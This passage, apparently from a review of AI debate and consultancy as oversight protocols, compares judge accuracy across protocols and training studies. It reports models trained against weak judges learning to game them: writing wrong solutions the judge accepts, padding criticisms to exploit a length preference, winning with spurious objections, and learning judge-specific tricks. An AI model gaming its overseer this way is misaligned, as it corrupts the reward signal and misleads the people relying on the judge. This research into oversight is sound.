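| Protocol | All questions | Model would choose correctly | Model would choose wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
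| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Assigned consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Debate beats assigned consultancy by 9 points, ensembled consultancy by 5 and double consultancy by 2. Giving the judge an advocate for each answer therefore accounts for about 7 of the 9 points. Every protocol scored at least slightly above the 66% that a judge would have scored by always agreeing with the debater model's own choice.

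The 4 points gained by ensembling could come from removing a lean towards or against the consultant, but a second consultancy also gives the judge more evidence. Suppose a judge has no lean, and its impressions of correct and incorrect consultants vary independently with the same normal spread. If it is right 68% of the time with one consultant, comparing two would raise this to about 75%, more than the observed 72%. Assigned consultancy is therefore a weak baseline even for an unbiased judge, because it leaves out half of the case.

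Most of debate's remaining lead over double consultancy comes from questions the model itself would have answered incorrectly. Debate leads by 3.7 points on those questions and by 0.3 points on the rest. Supervision matters most on the questions the model would get wrong, but there are only about 147 of them, so a 3.7-point lead amounts to five or six questions.

The last 2 points could come from rebuttal or from the different training that the debaters and consultants had received. To separate the two explanations, Arnesen and colleagues trained new models for a single turn. A one-turn debate contains no replies, so the judge sees the same format as in double consultancy. At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with debaters and consultants. From halfway through, the judge was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the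 difference was significant for all but the last consultant.

Judges were also about as accurate after one turn as after two, so debate's small lead over double consultancy in this experiment seems to come from training against an opponent, and hardly at all from the replies the judge reads. Replies might still matter with better debaters, since Llama 3 8B may not have been good at refuting arguments.

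After training to win, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before. The consultant quoted 70% less after training, though this change was barely significant, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech had already appeared in its first. An opponent with good evidence probably makes empty assertions less convincing, so a debater has more reason to find evidence of its own.

An untrained GPT-4o also judged the same models. The debaters' win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. The consultants seem to have learned more tricks that worked only on the judge used in their training.

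These results favour debate as a training method, but they come from a hidden-text task, where quoting more of the story is an obvious way to help the judge.

### Later experiments with optimised debaters

Newer studies use visible problems and let experts choose their own answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the model writes a solution and receives the judge's rating as its reward, which is very close to the open consultancy Roger proposed. In debate, another copy of the model criticises the solution before the judge rates it, and receives a higher reward when the judge rejects the solution.

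In the main result, the accuracy of the trained model's own answers peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% with the baseline, compared with 77.3% when the model was trained on the correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on the correct answers. The difference between debate and the baseline grew after the peak. In the baseline, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. This matters because a developer without the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

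In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long texts. The researchers had to penalise criticisms that exceeded a limit of at most 150 words, although they acknowledge that this can stop a critic from explaining a real flaw properly. They also describe a concurrent experiment by another team in which debate training improved the model's answers but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, which shows that a protocol can improve a model's answers while making the judge's verdicts worse.

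Letting the model reply to criticism may be more useful in training than in the tests with untrained debaters. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used an even weaker judge, the model learned to exploit it sooner, but allowing replies offset this.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training with less compute by generating many solutions and selecting those the judge rated highest. On a few programming problems, this selection made solutions more convincing but less accurate when there was no critic. Adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy. Also selecting the most effective criticisms made no measurable difference, so an ordinary prompted critic provided nearly all of the benefit.

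The group also let the lone expert think for as many extra words as there were in the longest debate transcript. Debate still did better on the programming problems and on ARC-AGI puzzles, but not on formal mathematical proofs. The main analysis had only 28 questions, which the group chose because the expert often failed them. However, a second set of 30 randomly chosen questions gave similar results.

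None of these newer training experiments includes ensembled or double consultancy. They compare an expert who faces a critic with one who does not, so they cannot show whether a second, independent solution would help the judge as much as a critic's response to the first. Elasky and colleagues did test a second consultant, but their experts had no training in either protocol, so the test does not answer this question for trained experts.
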